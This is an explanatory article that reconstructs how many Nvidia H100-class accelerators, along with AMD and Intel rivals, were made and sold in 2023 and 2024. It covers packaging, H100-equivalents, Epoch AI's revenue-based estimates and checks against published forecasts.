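# How many AI accelerators were made in 2023 and 2024: Nvidia's H100 generation, AMD, Intel and the growth of training compute

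## What is an H100-class accelerator, and how is one made, sold and counted?

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies use accelerators to train AI models, which means setting a model's internal numbers from data, and then to run the trained models for users, which the industry calls inference. The most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024 was the H100, from the American chip designer Nvidia. AMD and Intel sold rival chips, and Google and Amazon designed accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Makers rarely disclose how many they sell, so outsiders estimate the number from revenue, prices, factory capacity and occasional remarks by executives. Their estimates differ, partly because outsiders do not always count the same thing.

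Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The entries of the result do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can compute many of them at once. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100's peak rate in 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, is 989 trillion operations per second, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. One H100 running constantly at that rate would take about 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand would take a little under two months, and longer in practice, because no large training run keeps its chips at their peak.

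Forecasters count chips because of that arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Longer runs and faster chips can supply some of that growth, and the rest has to come from more chips. Developers also need chips for experiments before a large run and for inference after it. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's open database of estimates, describes the total quantity of chips as a key factor in training, experiments and inference.

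### Inside the package

An H100 is a package of seven pieces of silicon. *AI Capacity Constraints*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) for SemiAnalysis, describes its layout. The processor die is in the middle and has an area of 814 mm², close to the largest that lithography tools can print in one piece (26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm²). Six positions for stacks of memory surround it. In the common SXM version, five of them hold 16 GB each, which gives the H100 its 80 GB, and the sixth can hold a blank piece of silicon for structural support.

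The stacks are high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Each one typically has eight memory dies on top of a controller die, connected vertically through the silicon. A stack exchanges data over 1,024 lines at once, compared with 64 for a standard server memory module, and the lines are millimetres long instead of centimetres, which saves power. Accelerators need fast memory because their arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Even at the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, reading all 80 GB once takes about 24 milliseconds. In that time, the processor can carry out about 24 trillion 16-bit operations.

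Wires that dense cannot run across an ordinary circuit board, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon base called an interposer. It then attaches the interposer to a substrate that connects to the rest of the machine. TSMC calls this CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate. Almost every leading accelerator of the period used both CoWoS and HBM, and in mid-2023 the supply of these two, not of processor dies, was limiting production.

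The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory, and the H800 and H20 are Hopper variants that Nvidia made for China under American export controls. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, followed in late 2024. "H100-class" loosely describes any accelerator with about the H100's rated throughput. It includes the H200, the H800, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3, but not the much slower H20.

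### From wafer to data centre

TSMC makes the H100's processor in its Fab 18 in Tainan, using a version of its 5-nanometre process that it customised for Nvidia. Turning a blank silicon wafer into a wafer full of processors takes several months. According to Patel and his co-authors, Nvidia ordered many more wafers in 2023 than anyone could yet package, and TSMC stored them almost finished, as its own inventory, in what the industry calls a die bank. A count of wafers from that year would therefore overstate the number of usable H100s.

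After the chip is packaged and tested, Foxconn mounts it on a module. Wistron then puts eight modules on a baseboard with four switch chips, which carry data between the modules. Nvidia owns the chips throughout because it supplies them to both contractors on consignment. It books revenue when the finished baseboard leaves for a server maker such as Super Micro, which adds ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The result is called an HGX server. Nvidia also sells its own complete eight-chip server, called DGX.

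How long it takes to make and sell an accelerator depends on the starting point. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) trace an imaginary order that Nvidia places in March. Nvidia recognises the revenue in July, Super Micro recognises its own in October, and CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, can offer the servers to customers only in November. They say they exaggerated the example to show how revenue dates drift apart, and that each step is usually faster. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read blog post on the shortage, gives six months from the start of production to a chip that is ready for sale, but its author got that figure from one conversation and had not confirmed it.

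Epoch AI's work on chip components uses much shorter lags, about ten weeks before the sale for the processor wafer and about eight for packaging and memory. These conflict less with the two older figures than they seem to, because Epoch measures the wafer's lag from when TSMC finishes it, which leaves out the months of wafer processing that the older figures include.

Even an eight-week lag can change an annual total when output is rising fast. To allow for the lag, Epoch assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. If the same split held throughout 2023, Epoch's sales table of January 2026 implies that about 367,000 of the H100s and H200s Nvidia sold in early 2024 had entered packaging by the end of 2023, while only about 38,000 of those it sold in early 2023 had entered packaging in 2022. An estimate of H100s packaged in 2023 should therefore be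 about 330,000 higher than an estimate of H100s sold that year, even if both are right.

### Produced, sold, shipped and installed

A chip counts as produced once it has passed packaging and testing, as shipped once it has gone to a buyer, and as sold once the seller books the revenue, which for Nvidia happens at about the time of shipment. It counts as installed once it is running in a data centre. In company accounts, "work in process" covers chips still moving through the factories, and "finished goods" covers complete products without a buyer. The number of chips made but not yet sold can be large. At the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch cites, Nvidia held roughly 700,000 finished H200s that it probably meant to sell in China once exports were allowed.

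The gap between shipment and installation is harder to see from outside, because a delivered server may wait for a building, power or network equipment. Epoch tries to count chips that have reached the buyer and are ready to install, whether or not they are online. It does not subtract retired chips, so its running total, the compute stock, includes everything delivered since its data begin (2022 for Nvidia). Retirements should have little effect on the totals for 2023 and 2024, since accelerators usually last several years and most of the stock was new.

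Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January (Our World in Data, 2026) and is named after the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2024 ran from February 2023 to January 2024, so all but one month of it fell in calendar 2023. Treating its figures as those for calendar 2024 would greatly understate that year's sales, because Nvidia's revenue from AI computing grew about 2.6-fold from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025.

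Nvidia's fiscal quarters also end a month later than calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales are constant within each quarter, so it assigns two-thirds of the chips sold from November to January to the old calendar year and one-third to the new one. When sales are rising, January accounts for more than a third of the quarter's sales, so this method assigns slightly too many chips to the old year. Over a whole calendar year, the error at the start partly cancels the error at the end. AMD's quarters match the calendar and need no conversion.

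### Adding unlike chips together

A plain count of accelerators treats a 2020 chip and a 2024 chip as equal. Epoch's remedy is the H100-equivalent, which weights each chip by its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion dense operations per second. "Dense" means that the rate excludes a mode in which the chip skips zeros, which makers often use for their headline numbers. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents.

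| Chip | Maker | First shipped or launched | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | June 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 0.32 |
| A800 | Nvidia (for China) | October 2022 | 40 or 80 GB | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | Late 2022 | 80 GB | 1 |
| H800 | Nvidia (for China) | Late 2022 | 80 GB | 1 |
| MI300X | AMD | December 2023 | 192 GB | 1.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia (for China) | February 2024 | 96 GB | 0.15 |
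| H200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 141 GB | 1 |
| Gaudi 3 | Intel | April 2024 (launch) | 128 GB | About 0.9 |
| B200 | Nvidia | Late 2024 | 180 GB | 2.3 (2.5 in GB200 systems) |

Most values in the last column are Epoch AI's H100-equivalents divided by its unit counts, both from its January 2026 table. Epoch groups the H200 with the H100 because they share a processor and Nvidia does not report them separately. The B200's value is half the 4-bit rate in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, divided by the H100's 8-bit rate. It is about a tenth higher in the GB200 systems that most buyers chose, because Nvidia rates each chip higher there. Gaudi 3's value is based on Intel's own rating of roughly 1,800 trillion operations per second, because Epoch does not track that chip.

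One million H20s equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents, while one million MI300Xs equal about 1.3 million, or almost nine times as much arithmetic. Analysts quoted by Reuters put Nvidia's 2024 sales of the H20 at about a million. Counting each of those chips as one H100 would overstate that year's supply of training compute by hundreds of thousands of H100s.

### Where the unit misleads

Real speeds differ from peak arithmetic specifications, and the A100 gives a rough idea of how much. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* collected 2023 tests in which an H100 trained models about 2.3 times as fast as an A100 and ran them about 3.5 times as fast, both with 16-bit numbers. By these tests, an A100 was equivalent to 0.43 of an H100 in training and 0.29 in inference, while the formula gives 0.32. The agreement is tolerable for these two chips, which come from the same maker and have similar software and similar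 memory for their time, but it is worse for other pairs.

The formula does not include memory, so the H200 scores the same as the H100, although it holds 76% more data and reads it 43% faster. The H20 is the extreme case. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that Nvidia cut it down to meet export thresholds on processing performance. The chip lost most of its arithmetic performance but kept its memory, which is larger than the H100's, so it runs large models far better than its score of 0.15 suggests.

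The count also leaves out networking. Large models run across many chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. The H800 counts as one H100 because it has the same 8-bit rate, even though its links to other chips are slower. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investor's essay, cites SemiAnalysis measurements of a B200 running the model DeepSeek R1. The chip produced 941 tokens (short pieces of text) per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that links 72 chips closely together.

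The essay's software example is even more striking. In February 2026 AMD's MI355X, a successor to the MI300X, ran one model at 192 tokens per second. By May it reached 3,660, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. Most of that nineteenfold gain probably reflects how poor the first version was, but it does show why a buyer in 2024 might have hesitated to count an MI300X as 1.3 H100s based on specifications alone.

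Comparing chips on 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones usually makes little difference to the ratio between them. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take less work to process, and on most chips halving the bits doubles the peak rate. Gaudi 3 is an exception, because it handles 16-bit numbers about as fast as 8-bit ones. *AI Hardware*, an online guide, repeats a claim that Gaudi 3 has 1.84 times the H100's computing power, which is consistent with a comparison in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic it is slightly slower than the H100. Blackwell chips also support 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not. In that format a B200 has about 4.5 times the H100's best rate, roughly double the B200's official score.

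### An alternative for inference

These problems are worst for inference, and in November 2026 Epoch introduced a separate measure for it, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP per second. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the system has already processed and stored. Memory matters a great deal because processing the new tokens takes relatively little arithmetic, while the stored text must be held and read repeatedly.

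On this measure one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, is worth eight H200s, but measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic it is worth about two and a half. The choice of measure also affects world totals. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

The index models hardware but leaves out the maturity of the software. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The index also doesn't measure training, where chips spend more of their time on arithmetic and the H100-equivalent is the better guide.

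The choice between the two measures matters less for 2023 and 2024 than for later years. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 brought in about four-fifths of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing in that period. Those two chips belong to the same generation, so they can be added together without conversion. The H20 needs more care, because counting a million of them as 150,000 H100s is reasonable for training but much too low for inference.

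## How are chip sales worked out from a company's revenue?

The number of chips sold equals the revenue from the chip divided by its average selling price. Outsiders have to estimate both figures for Nvidia, because its quarterly reports combine the revenue from all its AI computing products and it negotiates prices in private. Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of how to make these estimates, and Epoch has released the code. Epoch uses much the same method for AMD, with an extra step because AMD reports accelerators and ordinary server processors together.

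### Splitting up the revenue

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips, and Epoch leaves it out. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*, compute revenue was $38.95 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Epoch's table has $102.3 billion for the second year, and the difference equals the revenue from fewer than 4,000 H100s. Gaming cards and chips for cars belong to other divisions, so they are not counted.

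Some of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from AI software and DGX Cloud, its computing rental service, rather than from hardware. Epoch estimates that the two brought in about $2 billion in 2024 and assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue. Excluding DGX Cloud revenue probably leaves few chips uncounted, since Nvidia mostly runs the service on chips that it has sold to other companies and rents back.

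Epoch then divides each quarter's hardware revenue among chip models, relying mainly on Nvidia executives' remarks when they present results. These remarks vary a lot in precision. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11.0 billion in revenue from the Blackwell generation. For the change from the A100 to the H100, executives said only that H100 revenue was "much higher" by January 2023 and that the A100 was at its "tail end" by September 2023.

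Epoch estimates the revenue shares of Nvidia's chips for China mostly from China's share of Nvidia's sales. China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there, so Epoch attributes about 20% of revenue to those two chips. It attributes about 13% to the H20 on similar reasoning. That figure has some direct support, because H20 sales of $4.6 billion in spring 2025 were also about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue.

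Epoch treats sales of a few products as zero. The most important is the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU from 2023, because Epoch found little information about its sales. Any revenue Nvidia earned from the L40 is therefore counted as H100 revenue, which raises the estimated number of H100s sold.

### From dollars to chips

For each chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price

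Only the first term is known, so Epoch estimates the rest with a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch sets a range for each uncertain input and specifies how likely each value is. The computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process with new values. One run for fiscal 2025 might use a hardware share of 98% and an H100 price of $26,500, which gives about 2.9 million H100s and H200s. The next might use 96% and $30,500, which gives about 2.5 million. After thousands of runs, the middle result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

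Epoch models prices with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. Errors are then proportional, so the price is as likely to be a tenth too high as about a tenth too low. The centre of the range is the square root of the product of its two ends. For H100s and H200s in 2024, Epoch's range is $25,000 to $32,000, with a centre of about $28,200.

In the quarterly table that Epoch AI released in January 2026, the interval for H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 15% below the median to 18% above it. The price range alone would produce an interval from about 12% below to 13% above. The rest comes from uncertainty about the product mix and the hardware share.

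Adding up the low ends and the high ends of these four quarterly intervals gives an annual interval that may be only slightly too wide. If the quarterly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the annual interval should be narrower in percentage terms than the quarterly ones. But a price estimate that is too low in one quarter is probably too low in the next as well, so less of the error cancels.

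Epoch also uses price ranges for the other chips, with $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100 and for the H20 in 2024, and $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800. The H800 range is close to the H100's because Reuters reported eight-chip H800 servers at about $280,000, while SemiAnalysis put a comparable H100 server at $270,000. Errors in the product mix affect the chip count more when the chips differ more in price. At Epoch's central prices for 2023, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s or about 82,000 A100s.

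### The price of an H100

Press estimates of the H100's price mostly fell between $20,000 and $40,000. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips* (2023) used that range to test a claim by the research firm Omdia that Nvidia had sold 500,000 H100s in one quarter. Half a million chips at those prices would bring in $10 billion to $20 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $14.5 billion, and the article concluded that the figures were consistent. This is a weak test, because the same revenue and prices are consistent with anywhere from 363,000 to 725,000 chips, and the $14.5 billion also included networking and every other data-centre chip.

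Part of the spread arises because some prices are for the chip and others for a share of a whole server. Epoch gathered reports from CNBC, the *Financial Times* and SemiAnalysis, as well as public price listings:

| Date | Source | Price per GPU | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SemiAnalysis | $24,000 | GPUs in an eight-GPU server |
| May 2023 | SemiAnalysis | $34,000 | The whole server |
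| March 2024 | Analysts, in CNBC | $25,000–40,000 | Unclear |
| September 2024 | SemiAnalysis, in the *Financial Times* | $20,000–23,000 | The H100, after a price cut |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | $23,700 | The whole server, for the largest cloud companies |
| Various | Public listings | About $35,000 | The whole server |

Apart from the servers, the prices reported for 2024 and 2025 are fairly consistent, in the low to mid $20,000s. The 2023 price is less certain because Epoch found no other report of H100s at $24,000 in the middle of that year, when they were scarce. Buyers may have got that price only by buying the rest of the server too.

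When Nvidia sells a complete server, its compute revenue also includes ordinary processors and other parts, so revenue per GPU is higher than the price of the GPU. SemiAnalysis' figures from 2023 imply that a full server costs 38% more than its eight GPUs, so other parts account for about 28% of the server's price. An article from the same year, which Epoch cites, put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of its data-centre revenue, on the grounds that other server makers "would be screaming" if the share were any higher. Together, the two figures suggest that the other parts made up 5% or 6% of data-centre revenue, and Nvidia counts some of those parts as networking.

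The H200 probably raised the average price in 2024. It has 61 GB more memory than the H100, which at $10 to $20 per gigabyte adds about $1,000 to the cost of making it. If Nvidia kept its usual gross margin of about 75%, the price would rise by four times that, or about $4,000. SemiAnalysis nevertheless listed both chips at $24,000 in 2024, which Epoch takes as a sign of rounding.

Epoch settled on $27,000 to $35,000 per chip for 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. The 2024 range is higher than reported prices of $20,000 to $24,000, but a rough reconstruction accounts for much of the difference. If the H100 sold for $24,000, the H200 sold for $4,000 more and made up a third of the two chips' unit sales that year, and server parts added 6%, Nvidia would have earned about $27,000 per chip. Epoch's central value is still about 5% higher. Epoch says it raised the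 2024 and 2025 ranges partly because of server revenue and partly because of Nvidia's own statement about how many chips it had sold.

The model's prices are therefore better understood as Nvidia's revenue per chip than as the price of a bare H100. Epoch AI is not entirely consistent about this, since its later analysis of performance per dollar uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, and describes these as prices for the card or module without the server. The January 2026 table uses another price, a flat $25,000, to convert H100s and H200s into total spending, so dividing revenue by $25,000 will not reproduce the table's unit counts.

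### Fiscal 2025 by hand

The calculation for fiscal 2025 is short enough to do without a simulation. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in Epoch's table. Software and cloud services, at about 3%, take away $3.1 billion, and Blackwell takes away another $11 billion. For the H20, analysts whom Reuters quoted estimated a little over $12 billion in 2024. The remainder is the revenue from H100s and H200s:

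$102.3 billion − $3.1 billion − $11 billion − $12 billion = $76.2 billion

At $28,200 each, that is about 2.7 million chips. Epoch's quarterly table adds up to 2.67 million for calendar 2024, which began and ended about four weeks earlier, so the short version reproduces the full simulation well. Other prices give quite different answers:

| Revenue per chip | H100s and H200s sold in fiscal 2025 |
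|---|---|
| $20,000 (low end of press estimates) | 3.8 million |
| $25,000 (low end of Epoch's 2024 range) | 3.0 million |
| $28,200 (Epoch's central value) | 2.7 million |
| $32,000 (high end of Epoch's 2024 range) | 2.4 million |
| $40,000 (high end of press estimates) | 1.9 million |

Near the central value, a $1,000 change in the price per chip changes the count by about 95,000 chips. The deductions matter less, because each additional $1 billion deducted lowers the count by only about 35,000. Using Epoch's 13% share for the H20 instead of Reuters' figure would raise the H20 deduction to $13.3 billion and remove about 46,000 H100s and H200s. Raising the share of revenue assigned to software and cloud services from 1% to 5% lowers the count by about 145,000.

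Blackwell revenue is the most certain amount to subtract because the figure comes from Nvidia, although Nvidia did not specify whether its $11.0 billion included networking. If it did, less needs to be subtracted from compute revenue, and the H100 count is slightly higher. Subtracting L40 sales lowers the H100 count. For example, L40 sales of $2 billion would reduce it by about 70,000 chips.

All of these figures leave out unsold chips. Nvidia held $10.1 billion of inventory at the end of fiscal 2025, up from $7.7 billion a quarter earlier, but that total includes parts and can't be converted directly into a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components adjusts for changes in inventory.

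### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a sales figure that outsiders could use to test their models. In a keynote in Washington, he put sales of Hopper over its "entire life" at 4 million GPUs, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that these sales brought in $100 billion between 2023 and 2025, though it misprints the number of chips as four billion. Morningstar's *Nvidia* gives the same revenue. Huang's figures exclude China, and therefore the H800 and H20. They imply an average of $25,000 per chip.

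Epoch's model estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, about 8% more than Huang's count. The revenue fits Huang's count less well. Epoch multiplies Nvidia's compute revenue by its estimates of Hopper's share and gets about $126 billion. If the average price was $25,000, that revenue would mean about 5 million chips.

Rounding could explain the whole difference. If Huang rounded both numbers to one significant digit, Hopper revenue could have been between $95 billion and $150 billion, and the number of chips between 3.5 million and 4.5 million. Both of Epoch's results fall within those ranges. But the average price could then be anywhere from about $21,000 to $43,000, which is no more informative than the press estimates. Huang also may not have rounded so freely. He described the $500 billion that Nvidia expected from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin,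 as five times Hopper's figure, but it is only about four times $126 billion.

Epoch's other explanations look too small to account for the missing $26 billion on their own. Server parts, at 5% or 6% of revenue, would account for about $7 billion, and Huang's total should arguably include them. L40 sales would have to be close to $20 billion, but one analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Software and cloud revenue could be higher than Epoch assumes, but it was only about $2 billion in 2024. Together, these might cover half of the gap.

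Epoch may also have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. Its model gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, compared with Huang's 3 million. (Huang said 6 million because he counted the two processor dies in each package separately.) The difference of 460,000 chips, at roughly $38,000 each, would be worth about $17 billion. Subtracting that from Epoch's Hopper revenue would leave $109 billion, much closer to Huang's figure for Hopper.

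The timing makes such a large correction unlikely. Nvidia stated Blackwell's revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, so most of the $17 billion would have to come from later quarters. In Epoch's performance-per-dollar data, H100s and H200s account for only about $18 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Nearly all of that would have to be reassigned, even though Nvidia's sales of those chips rose in the middle of that year. It is still possible that a smaller amount was misallocated or that the Blackwell price used is too high.

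Huang first said the figures excluded China and Asia, then corrected himself to China alone. If they did leave out other Asian customers, Nvidia's full total would be higher and perhaps closer to Epoch's.

It is also unclear whether the $100 billion includes networking. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, reports that Nvidia clarified that the $500 billion for Blackwell and Rubin does include it. Networking was 18% of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2024 and 11% in fiscal 2025. If it made up a similar share of Hopper's $100 billion, the chips themselves brought in $82 billion to $89 billion, or about $20,500 to $22,000 each. Those prices would match the reports of late 2024, but the gap with Epoch's $126 billion would widen to around $40 billion.

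The agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch took Huang's count into account when it adjusted its prices. Epoch first published its data on 8 January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) disclosed that a bug had made the code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch intended, and so underestimate the number of chips. Fixing the bug pushed the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative total close to its original value.

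The adjustment was reasonable, since Huang's count is better evidence than most price reports. But the 4 million is now partly an input to the model, so it is no longer a fully independent check. The prices Epoch originally intended to use pointed to a higher total. A lifetime count also cannot test how Epoch divides sales between years, because moving 200,000 chips from 2023 to 2024 would leave the 4.3 million unchanged.

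## How many H100-class GPUs did Nvidia ship in 2023?

Huang's lifetime total for Hopper doesn't show how many Nvidia sold each year, and published figures for 2023 differ almost sevenfold. The *Financial Times* gave the lowest, reporting in August 2023 that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s that year. The research firm TechInsights gave the highest, a count of 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs. The figures in between are two quarterly counts by Omdia, a forecast by Patel and colleagues, and Epoch AI's estimate of about 889,000 H100s and 116,000 H800s.

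| Estimator | Published | Number | What it counts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | July 2023 | Over 400,000 a quarter | H100s, with no date for reaching that rate | Forecast from supply-chain research |
| *Financial Times* | August 2023 | About 550,000 | H100s in 2023 | Forecast from unnamed sources |
| Omdia | Second half of 2023 | Over 300,000 | H100s in the second quarter | Estimate after the quarter |
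| Omdia | Late 2023 | Nearly 500,000 | A100s and H100s in the third quarter | Estimate after the quarter |
| TechInsights | June 2024 | 3.76 million | All Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 2023 | Estimate after the year |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | 889,000 and 116,000 | H100s and H800s in 2023 | Estimate after the year, from revenue and prices |

### Epoch's count by quarter

Epoch's estimate is the easiest to check, because Epoch has published its calculation and gives an interval for every quarter. Epoch counts the H100 and H200 together, but the H200 went on sale only in 2024, so all the chips in that category in 2023 were H100s.

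| Quarter of 2023 | H100 (90% interval) | H800 | A100 | A800 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57,000 (48,000–67,000) | 7,000 | 59,000 | 29,000 | 152,000 |
| Second | 151,000 (128,000–179,000) | 32,000 | 64,000 | 26,000 | 274,000 |
| Third | 260,000 (219,000–307,000) | 57,000 | 55,000 | 28,000 | 400,000 |
| Fourth | 422,000 (356,000–501,000) | 20,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 466,000 |
| Year | 889,000 (751,000–1,054,000) | 116,000 | 193,000 | 93,000 | 1,292,000 |

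The interval for the year is the sum of the quarterly intervals, so it may be slightly too wide. These counts are from the January 2026 release; Epoch AI last updated its downloadable data on 24 November 2026.

Nvidia sold 77% of the year's H100s in the second half and almost half of them in the last three months. Its data-centre revenue rose from about $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in April to $10.3 billion, $14.5 billion and $18.4 billion in the next three quarters, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. Revenue grew about fourfold, while H100 sales grew more than sevenfold. The difference is mostly due to the A100, which the H100 was replacing. In the first quarter Nvidia still sold more A100s and A800s than H100s and H800s.

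### The chips made for China

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 to keep selling to Chinese companies under American export rules. Epoch AI dates the first A800 shipments to October 2022 and the first H800 shipments to late 2022. The US government banned sales of both chips to China in October 2023. Epoch's fourth-quarter figure for each chip is about a third of its third-quarter figure, as one would expect if sales stopped at the end of October.

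Chinese companies were stocking up before the rules tightened. In July 2023, Patel and his co-authors cited a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was ordering more than $1 billion worth of H800s and A800s. At Epoch's central prices, $1 billion buys about 34,000 H800s or 82,000 A800s. If Nvidia delivered the whole order in 2023, it would make up more than a fifth of the roughly $4.6 billion in sales that Epoch's counts imply for both chips that year.

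The price of an H800 is uncertain. Epoch found an article that gave "street" prices of $35,000 to $69,000, but Epoch assumes that Nvidia received $25,000 to $35,000. That seems reasonable, since Nvidia doesn't receive resellers' markups. If Nvidia charged more, it sold fewer H800s than Epoch estimates.

The H800 belongs in a world total of H100-class chips because its peak arithmetic matches the H100's, but not in an estimate of what American companies could buy. The older A100s and A800s matter much less in either case, since Epoch's figure of 286,000 for the two combined equals only about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

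### The forecasts of mid-2023

The forecast of 550,000 appeared in an article about chip purchases by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The article, which Today in the Markets reposted, attributes the forecast to several sources close to Nvidia and TSMC and says that Nvidia declined to comment. AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023) nevertheless credited it to Nvidia, making it seem more authoritative than it was.

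AIwire also said the 550,000 might or might not include chips for China. That uncertainty cannot explain the gap with Epoch's figure of 889,000, which already excludes the H800. If the 550,000 includes H800s, the like-for-like gap is even larger.

The figure of 550,000 is too low to match Nvidia's eventual H100 revenue. Epoch's estimate implies about $27.3 billion of H100 sales in 2023, so 550,000 chips would have had to sell for nearly $50,000 each. TechSpot, in its account of the *Financial Times* article, put the price at $40,000, which was at the top of the range reported in the press. At that price, the same revenue means about 680,000 H100s. Subtracting another $3 billion for the L40, the cheaper data-centre GPU that Epoch leaves out, still leaves more than 600,000.

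The sources may have described Nvidia's plan accurately as it stood in August. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 207,000 H100s by the end of June and about 682,000 in the second half of the year. A total of 550,000 would have required only 343,000 in the second half, about half as many. Packaging was limiting supply that summer and TSMC was adding capacity, so a plan could go out of date within months.

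Patel and his co-authors were closer to what happened. They wrote in early July that Nvidia would be "ramping to ship" more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. Nvidia had yet to reach that rate, and they did not say when it would, so multiplying it by four to get 1.6 million does not give their forecast for 2023. Epoch's figure of 422,000 for the fourth quarter puts Nvidia at about that rate by the end of the year.

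### Omdia's second quarter

Omdia's first count became well known because the firm expressed it as a weight. Tom's Hardware reported Omdia's estimate that Nvidia had shipped more than 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023, weighing more than 900 tons in total at over 3 kg each with the heatsink. Omdia calculated the weight from the number of chips, so the weight is not evidence for the count. The weight may also be too high, since Tom's Hardware estimated that an average H100 weighed about 1.84 kg, which would make 300,000 of them about 550 tonnes.

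Nvidia's revenue is a better test. Nvidia reported $10.32 billion of data-centre revenue for May to July 2023, including networking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue hits record $30 billion on AI GPU boom* reports that networking revenue was $3.7 billion a year later, up 114%, which implies about $1.7 billion in the 2023 quarter. That leaves $8.6 billion for computing. At Epoch's central price for the year, $30,700, 300,000 H100s alone would have brought in $9.2 billion, more than all of Nvidia's computing revenue that quarter.

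The count of 300,000 chips is possible if the average price was lower. Subtracting about $1.1 billion for A100s and A800s (Epoch's estimate for the second calendar quarter) and 3% for software and cloud services leaves $7.2 billion, or $24,000 per chip. That matches the price SemiAnalysis gave in May, which may have been available only to buyers of complete servers. The count would also have to include H800s, as Tom's Hardware assumed.

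The 300,000 figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue for April to June, the quarter Omdia named. Data-centre revenue grew 141% in the quarter to July, so April was a much weaker month than July. If April to June is assigned a third of the earlier quarter's revenue and two-thirds of the later one's, with the same share for networking, computing revenue comes to about $6.9 billion. After the same deductions, 300,000 chips would have sold for less than $19,000 each.

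Omdia may have counted A100s too, as it did in its next report. Epoch's second-quarter total for all four chips is 274,000, about 9% below Omdia's 300,000. This explanation is a guess, since Tom's Hardware took Omdia's figure to exclude the older chips, but it requires less unusual prices than the alternatives.

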